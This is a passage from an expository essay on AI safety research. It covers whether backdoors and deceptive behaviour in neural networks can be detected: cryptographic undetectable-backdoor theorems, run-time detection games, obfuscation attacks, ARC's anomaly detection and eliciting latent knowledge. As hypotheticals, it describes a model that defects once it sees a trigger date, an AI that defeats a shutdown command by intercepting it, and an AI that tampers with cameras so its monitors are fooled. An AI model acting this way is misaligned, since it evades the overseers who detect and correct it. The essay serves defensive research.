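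Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that backdoors in classifiers are impossible to detect under standard cryptographic assumptions, but they proved a narrower result for testers who can see the weights. In practice, developers usually start with random weights and then change all of them by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge this and call their construction a proof of concept. They leave open how far the white-box backdoors could survive further training.

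### Extensions to deeper networks

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) are attempts to close this gap. Both extend the approach to image classifiers that have already been trained. The first paper explains why the step to ordinary models is difficult. When the weights come from a known random distribution, an honest network can be described exactly, and a backdoor is undetectable if the altered network matches that description. Nobody has such a description for the weights of a trained model. In a network with several layers, the effect of the backdoor must also carry through all of them.

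Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe these two lines of work as more practical than their own, but with guarantees that are computational or empirical. Their own guarantee holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. It covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is random, stays fixed during training and compresses its input into fewer numbers.
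- The later layers never stretch or shrink differences by more than a limited factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, as in most digital images.

The first condition is the most restrictive, since developers normally train the first layer along with the rest.

If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the difference between the honest and backdoored distributions is roughly the square root of m/n. At 10,000 to 1 compression, the difference would be about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Even with unlimited computing power, a tester could then be right at most about 50.5% of the time.

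With unlimited computing power, a detector could solve worst-case detection for ReLU networks by trying every combination of on and off units. But no amount of computing power makes tamper detection reliable for the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues describe, which disrupts the essay's ordering.

Their backdoor also works differently, because its key lets the owner change any input a great deal while barely changing the output, which might let a harmful item pass for a harmless one. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that nobody else can find such a pair of inputs efficiently, again assuming that lattice problems are hard. But honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs, and the adversary's advantage is knowing where they are. A test that detected the tampering would therefore reveal that somebody held a key, but a network that passed it would still contain dangerous pairs.

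Other researchers have used indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful cryptographic method for hiding how a program works, to put undetectable backdoors in arbitrary neural networks and language models. This approach covers far more models but remains impractical. Even the honest networks in that work have to contain obfuscated programs, as Bogdanov and colleagues point out, so the comparison is between two kinds of network that nobody trains.

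### What the theorems imply for trained networks

NP-hardness alone does not show that static detection is futile, because it concerns the hardest cases, and most cases could still be easy. The essay's own formula is an easy case. Nine of its 16 possible assignments satisfy every clause, so a random guess succeeds more often than not.

In the paper that contains their hardness proof, Katz and colleagues tested their algorithm on 45 networks from a prototype system for preventing collisions between unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units, so checking every combination of on and off units would have meant up to 2^300 cases. The algorithm could ignore most of these, and it proved several properties, including that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. But the running time could grow quickly. For one input, the algorithm took six seconds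 to prove that no change of up to 0.01 would alter the advice, and about four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. Success on networks with 300 units shows that NP-hard problems can be manageable in practice, but it is weak evidence about models with trillions of weights.

Sälzer and Lange are more pessimistic and consider it unlikely that anyone will find a practically useful class of networks for which the problem is always easy. But the classes they examined are defined by limits on the architecture and the permitted weights. The restriction that matters most for AI safety is to the networks that gradient descent tends to find within an architecture, and none of their results covers it.

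NP-hardness also does not rule out an efficient detector that certifies some networks as safe and rejects the rest, including many harmless ones. Developers could then train networks to pass it, much as Christiano suggested for verification. This approach helps less against undetectable backdoors, because a detector that rejected the backdoored classifiers would also have to reject almost all the honestly trained ones. Developers would have to change the training procedure instead, for example by using random numbers that the trainer cannot control, a remedy Goldwasser and colleagues discuss.

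A more basic problem is that worst-case detection may be defined too broadly to be useful. Goldwasser and colleagues cite mathematical work suggesting that some adversarial examples are unavoidable in classifiers with many inputs, and the essay describes modern models as full of them. If almost every network has some bad input, a detector that always answered "yes" would almost always be right but useless. The answer is informative only if a bad output is defined more narrowly, such as one that causes a catastrophe. This doesn't automatically make detection easier, though, because the 3SAT construction works for any behaviour that a network can be built to show only when its output reaches the threshold.

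Tamper detection has the same weakness. It tests whether somebody interfered with a network, but a network nobody tampered with may be just as dangerous. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, even for the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues planted in random Fourier features, somebody without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem still shows that the backdoored and untampered classifiers are indistinguishable, but missing this backdoor might make little difference to a user's safety.

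The cryptographic results also need an adversary who chooses the weights or random numbers to fit a secret, and gradient descent has no such secret. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a reason to think that this matters. He considers an attacker who can affect training only by labelling each training example as a trigger or not, according to a secret rule. If the trained model applies the rule correctly to new inputs, the training process must have learned it from the labels, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn it by running the same process. The attacker therefore cannot use labels to plant a rule that is too hard to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models and found that attacker and defender either both succeeded or both did no better than chance.

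This suggests that the hardness in the earlier theorems comes from giving the adversary direct access to the weights or the random numbers. But Kaneko's defender already has examples of the trigger, and his result is about reconstructing the rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. His argument also requires the training examples to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is meant to work. A deceptive model's trigger, such as the factors of RSA-2048, might never appear in training, which would leave a defender with no labelled examples to learn from.

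The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has replied to the objection that training is not an adversary, while defending a related impossibility result about run-time detection that also relies on obfuscation. ARC concedes that ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic construction. But it argues that trained networks are already obfuscated in an informal sense, since people still can't understand most of what happens inside them despite considerable effort. ARC therefore thinks researchers should treat obfuscation as a potential problem in practice.

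The reply is a good reason not to dismiss the theorems, but it relies on two different meanings of "obfuscated". Cryptographic obfuscation is designed to defeat every efficient algorithm. A trained network is hard for people to read because training didn't reward readability, but an algorithm might still be able to analyse it. ARC's own research depends on this possibility, because ARC is looking for formal descriptions of networks that an algorithm could use even if no person could follow them.

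None of these results settles how hard average-case detection is. A proof that it is easy or hard would need a precise account of which networks ordinary training produces and how often, and nobody has one for large models. To prove theorems about this problem, researchers have to replace real training with a simpler source of networks, such as random weights, and then argue separately that what they learn applies to trained networks.

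## Does seeing the input or the training process make detection easier?

A static detector gets only a network's weights. Researchers have tried to make detection easier by also giving the defender either the input the network is about to process or a record of its training. Knowing the input is enough if computing power is unlimited and the two functions differ rarely enough, but in the worst case it is not enough for a defender limited to polynomial time. The training record is the main hope for closing that gap, although nobody has proved that it would.

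### The run-time game

In the game that Christiano and colleagues use to define run-time detection, the attacker first commits to an input distribution D and an original function f from a known class. The trigger x\* is then drawn at random from D, and the attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class, which must differ from f at x\* but on at most a fraction ε of inputs. A coin toss decides whether the defender is given f and a fresh random input to judge, or f\* and x\*.

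The defender can read the full description of the function and run it on random inputs from D. If f\* breaks the attacker's limits, the defender wins that case automatically.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, defence would generally be impossible. The attacker would find two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which they differ as the trigger. Either function could be the original, so the defender could not tell which one was backdoored.

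Letting the attacker see the random trigger x\* before choosing f can be enough to defeat the defender. In the paper's example, each function is like a combination lock, outputting 1 on a single string of bits and 0 on every other string. With 30 bits, there are about a billion such locks. The attacker can choose the lock that x\* opens as f and another lock at random as f\*. These differ on only two of the roughly billion strings. Whichever function the coin toss selects, the defender almost certainly receives a random lock and a string that does not open it, and can only guess. Under the actual rules, the attacker has to choose f before seeing x\*. Since x\* almost certainly doesn't open f, the attacker has to choose the lock that x\* does open as f\*. The defender then wins by rejecting any string that opens the lock it receives.

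### Detection with unlimited computing power

How well the defender can do depends on how varied the class of functions is. The standard measure of this is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Functions that output 1 for numbers above some cut-off and 0 otherwise have VC dimension 1, because they can label a single number either way but can never give 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. Functions that output 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it have VC dimension 2, because they can label two numbers in all four ways but cannot label three numbers, in increasing order, 1, 0, 1. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights.

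Christiano and colleagues prove that an unlimited defender can win with probability approaching 1 exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. The best win probability the defender can guarantee is between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, with one half replacing either bound that falls below it. If d = 10,000 and the functions disagree on one input in 100 million (ε = 10⁻⁸), the defender can win at least 99.85% of the time.

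The winning strategy uses distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing one, and ensembling, which means combining the answers of several models. The defender runs the suspect function on random inputs, learns a new function from the results, and uses it to predict the answer for the input in question. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote differs from the suspect function's answer, the defender rejects.

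Suppose the suspect function has a backdoor and differs from the original on one input in 100 million. The chance that a million random samples miss every difference is 0.99999999 to the power 1,000,000, or about 99%. In that case, all the labels match the original function's, so the defender learns the same function as if the original had produced them. The learning algorithm in the proof is wrong on a random input with probability at most roughly d divided by the number of samples, which is 1% here. This bound also covers the trigger, because the trigger was drawn at random from the same distribution. The learned function therefore probably gives the original's answer on the trigger, while the suspect function does not.

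Using more samples improves the predictions but makes it more likely that the samples include a difference. The proof uses about 1/(5ε) samples in each round, or 20 million in this example, which gives each round roughly an 18% chance of including a difference. Because the rounds are independent, the chance that at least a quarter of 2,000 rounds include one is below 1 in 20,000. Voting helps less with prediction errors, because every round may be wrong about the same difficult input. These errors account for most of the remaining 0.15%.

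When ε is at least 1/d, an attacker can defeat this strategy and any other. The attacker takes d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, makes them equally likely, and labels them at random. Changing the trigger's label produces another function in the class whose labels look just as random. The defender can't infer the trigger's label from the others, and so can only guess whether it was changed.

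The Alignment Research Center thinks a deceptive model would probably fall on the defender's side of this line. If it differed from a well-behaved model on much more than 1/d of the training inputs, the differences would come up often enough for training to remove them. This assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of weights.

ARC nevertheless doubts that distillation plus ensembling would expose real deception. The strategy works because random samples are unlikely to include a random trigger, but a deceptive model's trigger would not be random. Training new models also repeats the kind of process that produced the deception, so they might be deceptive too. If they were, they would agree with the old model on the trigger, and the vote would not reveal the deception.

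There are other ways to replace a strange function with a similar but more normal one. For example, the defender could pick a replacement at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the number of inputs on which the two functions differ. Christiano and colleagues prove that this works almost as well in the game, and they consider it somewhat more promising for addressing deception. But ARC worries that preferring normal functions may favour deceptive models, because reasoning about how to achieve a goal may be a deeper and more general strategy than the alternatives.

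### Obfuscation and efficient defenders

The learning algorithm in the proof takes exponential time, but for some classes an efficient one can replace it. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from random examples, an efficient defender can protect the class, as long as ε is small enough. They also show that the reverse is false, using a set of random functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker never has a valid backdoored function to choose.

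General programs are much harder to defend. Christiano and colleagues consider Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates and are essentially as expressive as neural networks. They prove that no efficient defender can beat guessing by more than a negligible amount against the best attack on this class. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and relies on indistinguishability obfuscation.

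An obfuscator rewrites a program as a different program that behaves identically. With indistinguishability obfuscation, if two programs of the same size behave identically on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them a rewritten version came from. For example, if one program computes (x + 1)² and another computes x² + 2x + 1, nobody could feasibly work out from the obfuscated version which formula the programmer used. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to build an efficient obfuscator of this kind from well-studied assumptions about hard problems.

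The attacker also uses a pseudorandom function, which turns a secret key and an input into a bit that looks like a coin toss to anyone without the key. The attacker must be able to "puncture" the key, which means making a version that still gives the correct bit for every input except one and doesn't practically help anyone work out the bit for that input.

The attacker's original function is an obfuscated program that computes these bits with the full key. After the trigger is drawn at random, the attacker punctures the key at that input, stores the wrong bit for it in the program, and obfuscates the result. A third program, used only in the proof, has the punctured key but stores the correct bit. It behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from the backdoored program only in the stored bit, and someone with only the punctured key cannot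 tell the correct bit from the wrong one. Therefore, no efficient defender can distinguish the original program from the backdoored one.

These two functions disagree on only one of the 2^n possible inputs, where n is the number of input bits. That fraction is far below the threshold under which a defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins, so detection is hard only because computing time is limited.

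### Decision trees and the hope for mechanistic defences

Decision trees are a natural class of functions with a fast defence that involves no learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, and each result determines which bit it checks next, until it reaches a leaf that holds the output. A uniformly random input has a 1/2^k chance of following a particular path with k different checks. The defender counts the checks for the current input and rejects it if there are too many.

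Suppose that the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, the backdoored tree disagrees with the original on at most one input in 10 billion, and the defender rejects any input whose path has 17 or more checks. A random input has at most a 1 in 131,072 chance of reaching any particular leaf at that depth, so the false-alarm rate is below 1%. Because the trigger is also random, its path through the original tree has at most 16 checks more than 99% of the time. Every input that follows the trigger's paths in both trees gets conflicting outputs, so at most one input in 10 billion can follow both. The two paths must therefore contain at least 34 checks in total. If at most 16 are in the original tree, at least 18 are in the backdoored tree, so the defender rejects the trigger.

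This takes about as long as running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it uses how the function computes its answer and doesn't run the function on any other input. They think mechanistic defences may carry over to deceptive alignment better than learning does. The part of a deceptive model that concludes training is over should be active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs, and a defender might notice this.

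The tree result requires uniformly random inputs, and the same idea can fail even for slightly richer functions. Thomas Read found an example among Boolean formulas, which combine bits with "and" and "or". His original formula outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1, and the backdoored version also outputs 1 on one extra input. In the backdoored formula, every gate receives every possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight. With 30 bits, the trigger is one input in about a billion, but no gate receives an unusual combination when it arrives. An equivalent formula does contain a part that almost never outputs 1, so a defender might have to rewrite the formula first. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for polynomial-size Boolean formulas in general.

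### What a record of training could add

The obfuscation attack depends on keeping the key secret, because a defender who had the full key could compute the correct bit for the current input and compare it with the program's output. Hilton of the Alignment Research Center called this a silver lining in a 2024 talk. He suggested that researchers who study models' internals should also look at the training data and the model during training to see when a backdoor appears.

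Researchers who have only the finished weights may have no such option. The Alignment Research Center describes indistinguishability obfuscation as hiding everything about a program except its input-output behaviour, and concludes that standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case if an adversary could obfuscate a network's weights this way. The formal guarantee is weaker because it covers only pairs of programs that behave identically, but the attack on Boolean circuits shows that it is enough to hide a trigger.

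Watching training may help because some processes are easy to follow forwards and hard to reconstruct afterwards. For example, anyone who watched a computer multiply the two factors of RSA-2048 would know the factors. ARC therefore plans to record new structure as training adds it to the weights. Whenever the model learned a fact, a description of it would go into the explanation that ARC's algorithms use to estimate the model's behaviour. If the model discovered that a chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, the estimate of catastrophic risk would reflect this even if no person knew it. ARC accepts that this is loosely like training a second model that is inherently honest.

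No theorem yet supports the plan. The Alignment Research Center has proposed a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's whole computation, as a stand-in for observing training, but has left it for future research. The secret key also makes the problem look easier than it probably is. It is a short string with a known purpose, so a defender who has it knows how to use it. Gradient descent makes a long series of small changes to numbers, none labelled with its purpose. A complete record of training would contain the information the defender needs, but the defender would still have to recognise it.

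ARC has also suggested changing the restrictions on the attacker. The attacker might have limited computing power, or might be free to choose any trigger that passes a computationally demanding test. The rules could also require the original function to come from training on a dataset. If the attacker could alter part of that dataset, the attack would be a form of data poisoning, which Kaneko studied.

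### Is there a short digest of training?

In principle, the training data and the random numbers used in training are a complete record of the process, because developers could use them to rerun it. But this record may be far longer than the model. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson asks whether a short digest would be just as useful, a problem he learned from Eric Neyman at ARC.

Let x be the data and random numbers used in training, and let f(x) be the trained model. If the model is n bits long, x might be n² bits, so a model of a million bits would have an x of a trillion bits. Some properties of the model depend only on f(x) but may be practical to compute only with x. Neyman's problem is whether there is always a digest of x that is efficient to compute from x, has a length proportional to n, and makes those properties efficient to compute.

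Aaronson's possible counterexample uses the mathematics of RSA encryption. Let N be the product of two large primes, and let f(x) be the remainder when b^x is divided by N, for some fixed number b. The properties of interest are the remainders of c^x for other numbers c that are powers of b. These depend only on f(x), because if c = b^k, then c^x = (b^x)^k. But finding k may be impractical, and then f(x) alone is not much help. Someone who knows x can still calculate the remainder of c^x directly.

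A short digest does exist in this example, namely the remainder when x is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1), because powers modulo N repeat with that period. With p = 3 and q = 11, N is 33 and the period is 20. If x is 1,234,567, the digest is 7. For b = 2, the trained "model" is 2^7 modulo 33, which is 29. For c = 8, 8^7 modulo 33 is 2, the same result as raising 8 to the power 1,234,567. With large primes, though, nobody knows how to compute this digest, or any other short one that works for every c, without factorising N.

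This is only a potential counterexample, since nobody has proved that no other digest exists. A large quantum computer could also factorise N. Geoffroy Couteau, a commenter on the essay, proposed an alternative based on fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data and can be made to resist quantum computers. Aaronson liked the idea but pointed out that somebody would have to create an encrypted key and keep the unencrypted key secret. It is unclear why a full history of training would leave out the key. Aaronson's own example avoids this problem, because a person could choose a large N at random without anyone knowing its factors.

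Monitoring might still work even if a counterexample were proven. The counterexample would show that, for some efficient process, no short record is good enough for every property of the result. But developers mainly need to estimate how likely a network trained by gradient descent is to cause a catastrophe. The counterexample would still be a setback, because ARC would have to identify something special about gradient descent, or about the properties it wants to estimate, that makes a short record sufficient.

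### What if training outruns the record?

ARC hopes to build its explanation of a network during training. In a 2026 reply in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher puts the target size of the explanation at roughly a trillion parameters for a trillion-parameter network. An explanation built on a limited budget might fall behind if the network acquired new structure faster than the explanation could be extended to cover it. There seems to be no published result on when this would happen.

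The difficulty is the total amount of computing required. Speed should not be a problem, because developers can pause training, save a copy of the weights, and wait for the recorder to catch up. The original essay, by a researcher who left ARC in January 2025, describes a plan in which the search for explanations may use only some percentage of the computing used for training. His example is a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. Connecting these facts could use up all the computing allowed for the search on rediscovering Newton's theory, so that the search never reached the part of the model that matters for deception. He saw no limit on how far the computing needed might exceed that used for training.

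According to the 2026 reply, ARC no longer expects to have to choose which parts of the model to explain. The explanation would cover all the structure the model learned, and the estimating algorithm would handle unimportant details by running longer. This may avoid the detour through Newton, but it gives the recorder more to keep up with. The reply concedes that the changes make the overall plan look much more ambitious.

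Even a small gap in the record could do disproportionate harm. In the obfuscation attack, an efficient defender with a record of everything except the secret key would still have to guess. Gaps might also accumulate if the recorder can recognise a new piece of structure only after describing the older pieces that the new one uses. The plan is most plausible if training adds structure in small pieces, each easy to identify given the earlier ones. If something complicated can develop across many weights before it has any noticeable effect, the recorder might not find it until much of the useful history has passed.

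The record also has to cover training from the start. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* considers a company that no longer trains models from scratch and only adapts a base model it made in 2024. The record would then lack the base model's training, which probably used most of the computing. The essay tentatively attributes to ARC the view that this could be fatal to the plan and that the company might have to train a new model.

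### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

The defender can also try to get answers that a backdoor cannot affect, without deciding whether one exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea. The defender needs to know something about the correct answers but does not need to understand the model.

For example, suppose inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and the correct answer for input x is the last three digits of 7x. A backdoored model is wrong on ten of these inputs, including 123. The defender knows that the correct rule is linear, so the answer for a sum is the sum of the answers, but does not know the multiplier. To find the answer for 123, the defender picks a random number, say 400, and runs the model on 400 and on 400 + 123 = 523. The outputs are 800 and 661. Subtracting 800 from 661 and adding 1000 to bring the result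 back into the range 0 to 999 gives 861, which is correct.

The attacker knew that 123 might come up but could not predict the random number. Each of the two inputs is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, so the chance that either output is wrong is at most 2%. With 15 random numbers and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong final answer is below one in a billion.

Christiano and colleagues summarise two versions of the 2024 results. In local mitigation, the defender produces a good answer for the current input, which is efficient when the correct function is almost linear or almost polynomial. In global mitigation, the defender produces an entire clean model, which works for "Fourier-heavy" functions, roughly those that correlate strongly with a few simple periodic patterns. Both versions allow the correct answers to depart somewhat from the simple rule, so a difference between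 the model's output and the corrected answer does not prove that there is a backdoor, and the corrected answers only have to be accurate on average.

The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors already contained a related defence. The defender averages the model's outputs over small random changes to the input, so that the attacker's chosen change no longer decides the result. This works only if the model satisfies a smoothness assumption. Aaronson reports that other researchers have pointed out technical issues with the paper's claims about undetectability, and he thinks they need further work. He also notes that an undetectable backdoor is not necessarily permanent. If developers hid a shutdown command in a model, for example, the model could defeat it without finding it, by adding a program that intercepts anything resembling a shutdown command.

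These defences seem unlikely to work against a deceptive model. Small random changes to a convincing document from 2032 would usually leave it convincing, so averaging over them would preserve the bad behaviour. The algebraic methods need a simple rule that the correct answers nearly follow, and nobody has one for the range of requests people make of a language model.

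## What has to be detected for a network to count as dangerous?

In the backdoor game, a network counts as dangerous if it departs from an original function that behaves well. A deceptive model has no such original, so researchers need another definition of danger. They could look for outputs that a catastrophe detector flags, outputs that look good for the wrong reason, or a harmful plan inside the model. A narrower target may be easier to detect, but it can leave a capable model more ways to do harm without meeting the definition.

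### Outputs that a catastrophe detector flags

To measure how often a model produces catastrophic outputs, researchers need a catastrophe detector and a description of the inputs the model will receive. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, describes how developers might get a detector from a weaker model that they trust. Given a very long time to reason about each action, the trusted model might reliably judge what a stronger, untrusted model proposes, but it would be too slow to check everything in deployment. ARC considered it possible that somebody would build such a detector, but mostly treated its existence as a temporary assumption.

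A separate neural network could generate the inputs from random numbers, which would make the whole question mathematical. But that network would have to learn from real data. According to a sceptical reply in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the approach therefore only moves the problem of explaining real data to another network.

A capable model could get past the detector by corrupting the evidence the detector relies on. Mark Xu of ARC described an extreme case to podcast host Daniel Filan, in which an AI kills almost everyone while making every camera and heartbeat sensor show healthy people. A lone survivor with access to all the world's sensors could not tell what had happened.

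In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano suggests estimating the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. This estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, unless an investigation would miss the takeover. A stricter question is how likely something would be to look horribly wrong if people shut down every AI and investigated at the most damning moment. Christiano thinks answers to questions like this would give developers most of what they want, although he calls the method far from bulletproof.

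Matolcsi doubts that having a slow detector would help much in building a fast one. He compares a strong chess program with minimax, which takes exponential time to search the possible continuations of a game. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the program's activations to steps of minimax to notice when the program plays badly on purpose. A fast test may still be possible, since a program that can find good moves may contain the information needed to recognise a deliberately bad one.

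### The diamond in the vault

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when people cannot check the answer themselves. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault, which stands for people who are alive and well, and an AI that is excellent at predicting what the vault's cameras will show. Suppose the AI predicts that the diamond will stay on camera under some plan. It may expect the diamond to stay in the vault, or somebody to leave a fake or tamper with the cameras. The predicted images could be identical in each case.

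Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to distinguish these cases by their causes. Developers collect situations where the diamond appears on camera and they are confident that nobody has tampered with anything. They then try to explain, in terms of the model's weights and the inputs, why the model so often predicts images of a diamond. If the model simulates physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. When the model predicts a diamond on a new input, the developers test whether this explanation still applies.

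Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video. The images still match, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The old explanation, that the atoms stayed in place, is now false.

This is a form of run-time detection that looks for unusual mechanisms, and an unusual input doesn't always involve one. Xu gave Filan the example of a model that adds two numbers larger than any it has seen before. If it uses the same algorithm as in training, there is nothing to flag. Developers don't have to list every kind of tampering in advance, but they do need a signal to explain, a clean set of examples and a precise definition of an explanation.

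ARC hopes the method would also expose deceptive alignment. ARC's example is a video predictor that secretly wants to maximise the number of paperclips. In training, the model predicts accurately because it believes it must to survive, so its answers depend on its beliefs about the world. In deployment, it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion, so its answers now depend on its strategy. Detecting this change could let developers shut the model down and retrain it. That would not be enough if the shutdown itself could cause a catastrophe, or if nobody could supply the right answer for retraining.

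### Which reasons are normal?

The diamond may appear on camera for many ordinary reasons, and the training data may contain a little unnoticed tampering. ARC therefore proposes choosing a small fraction ε, larger than the share of training cases that bad reasons could explain. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the cases might then be the complete set of good reasons. The detector flags an input if at least one such set fails to explain it.

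Suppose ε is 0.1%, and the diamond appears safe in training for these reasons:

| Reason | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 70% |
| A lock stops the thief | 29.92% |
| A guard dog stops the thief | 0.03% |
| Somebody tampers with the cameras | 0.05% |

Reasons other than tampering account for 99.95% of cases, so the detector flags an input where tampering makes the diamond appear. Reasons other than the lock account for only 70.08%, so the detector accepts the lock. But reasons other than the dog account for 99.97%, so it flags the dog as well. Making ε smaller would help only if developers could be sure that tampering was even rarer. The method also needs limits on how it divides up the reasons. If it could leave out any individual case, it could always leave out the one it was testing, so it would flag everything.

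New situations are a bigger problem. Xu and Filan discuss a meteor heading for Earth, where an AI might use a new mechanism either to deflect the meteor or to start a rebellion during the distraction. Xu wants to let the AI protect the diamond in any way, as long as the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason.

His suggested solution uses two sensors, a camera and a scale. Suppose the diamond is present half the time in training, and each sensor reads positive half the time. If the readings were independent, both would be positive a quarter of the time. In fact, both are positive half the time, because the diamond affects both. Any explanation that accounts for 99.9% of this pattern must include the diamond as a common cause, but it can leave out the rare occasions when separate errors affect both sensors at once.

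If a plan tampers with each sensor separately, the explanation can account for each reading without accounting for both together, so the detector flags the plan. If the plan deflects a meteor and the diamond survives, the diamond is still the common cause that accounts for both readings, even if the defence is new. This requires explanations that don't automatically combine "the camera is positive" and "the scale is positive" into "both are positive". A replica with the right look and weight could also be a common cause, so two sensors may not be enough to define a real diamond. ARC expects the much richer relationships in the real world to help, but paused most of this work until it better understood how explanations would work.

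### Objections to anomaly detection

Matolcsi expects false alarms to be common. In one of his examples, a robber sends nanobots to steal the diamond and the AI stops them with nanobots of its own. He doubts that any boundary would class this as normal and sensor tampering as abnormal. He fears that even a slightly unfamiliar drill might set off the detector, while his former colleagues expected false alarms only in more outlandish cases. ARC answers that false alarms may be acceptable in detecting deception, because people could review the flagged inputs, but this is feasible only if there are few enough to review.

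He also describes a proposal to test a plan by imagining that only part of it is carried out. Half-finished tampering might leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault, while a half-finished honest defence might lose the diamond but the cameras would still agree. But a robber may also tamper with the cameras, and if the AI then protected only half of them, they would disagree even though its plan was honest. According to Matolcsi, ARC had no proposed solution to this.

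Another objection is that a deceptive model may behave well in training and attack later for the same reason, because each action helps it gain power at the time. Filan gives the example of a model that checks the date every day and plans to take over on day 50. Xu replies that the explanation of its good behaviour in training must include the fact that the day was always before 50. That explanation no longer applies on day 50, so the model would be flagged. But a harmless model could also be flagged the first time it reads a new year in a document, and Xu accepts that this could produce too many false alarms.

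Xu thinks the problem is manageable when later inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. After a million clean examples, he expects a false-alarm rate of around one in a million even if the detector flags everything new. That estimate is reasonable for a single kind of rare event, but there may be many kinds. If there were 10,000, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any given input, about one input in 270 would contain a kind that was absent from the training examples.

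A further difficulty is that an explanation can refer to an agent's goals without describing how the agent achieves them. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that people can explain why a shop has food on its shelves by saying that the staff are competent and it is their job, without knowing how the food gets there. Similarly, an explanation that the vault's AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond would fit both honest protection and tampering. The problem is especially serious if the AI builds another AI to do the job. In a 2026 reply, ARC agrees that people would then be uncertain whether the new AI was aligned. ARC says its methods are meant to help align AI systems in the current paradigm, but does not promise that all the systems those AIs go on to build will be aligned.

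*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), treated finding the explanations as the main technical risk, but defining the task has also proved difficult. Mike Winer of ARC wrote in 2026 that nobody had turned anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for one. He could not begin to say how anomaly detection would work and thought his colleagues couldn't either, although many remained optimistic. ARC had mostly set the idea aside to work on why models perform well.

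*MAD Agenda*, a set of personal research notes, discusses an example from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that shows why even testing an explanation is difficult. The test replaces an input with another that should be equivalent if the explanation is right, and checks whether the model's performance stays the same. In the example, a model guesses the answers to easy questions but skips hard ones, so it scores zero on those. The explanation being tested, that the model answers hard questions correctly, is false. The test replaces half the hard questions with easy ones that the model gets right, but still awards 10 points for each, as if they were hard. The average score on hard questions rises from zero to five, so a poor explanation can appear better than it is.

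Researchers can test detectors without a general definition of a dangerous network. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* used models' internal features to flag inputs that differed substantially from those in training. Some detectors worked well, but only on some tasks.

### Can two mechanisms be impossible to tell apart?

Anomaly detection would fail if no efficient method could tell the normal mechanism from the bad one. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses tests for prime numbers to show what such a case might look like.

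The Fermat test for a number n uses a random positive whole number a below n. If dividing a^n by n leaves a remainder of a, then n passes. Primes always pass. For n = 7 and a = 2, for example, 2^7 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 2. For n = 15 and a = 2, the remainder is 8, so 15 fails.

A few numbers that are not prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because it has no repeated prime factor and because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor, all divide 560. These are arithmetical coincidences, whereas a prime passes just because it is prime.

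Suppose researchers knew only the Fermat test and asked an AI for a large prime with some additional property. If that property was rare among primes but common among other numbers, the AI might instead find a Carmichael number, which passes the test without being prime. Similarly, an AI that selects actions likely to produce pictures of smiling people might tamper with the cameras. If no efficient method could distinguish tampering from real happiness, the AI might not "know" which it had chosen either.

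The Rabin–Miller test improves on the Fermat test by also checking smaller powers. When n is an odd prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. For 561, 2^140 leaves 67, and 67² leaves 1, so 561 is not prime. ARC had no clear example of two mechanisms that no known efficient method could distinguish. But people knew the Fermat test for many years before they found better ones, and there is no obvious way to produce the better tests from it automatically. The post's guess is about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering.

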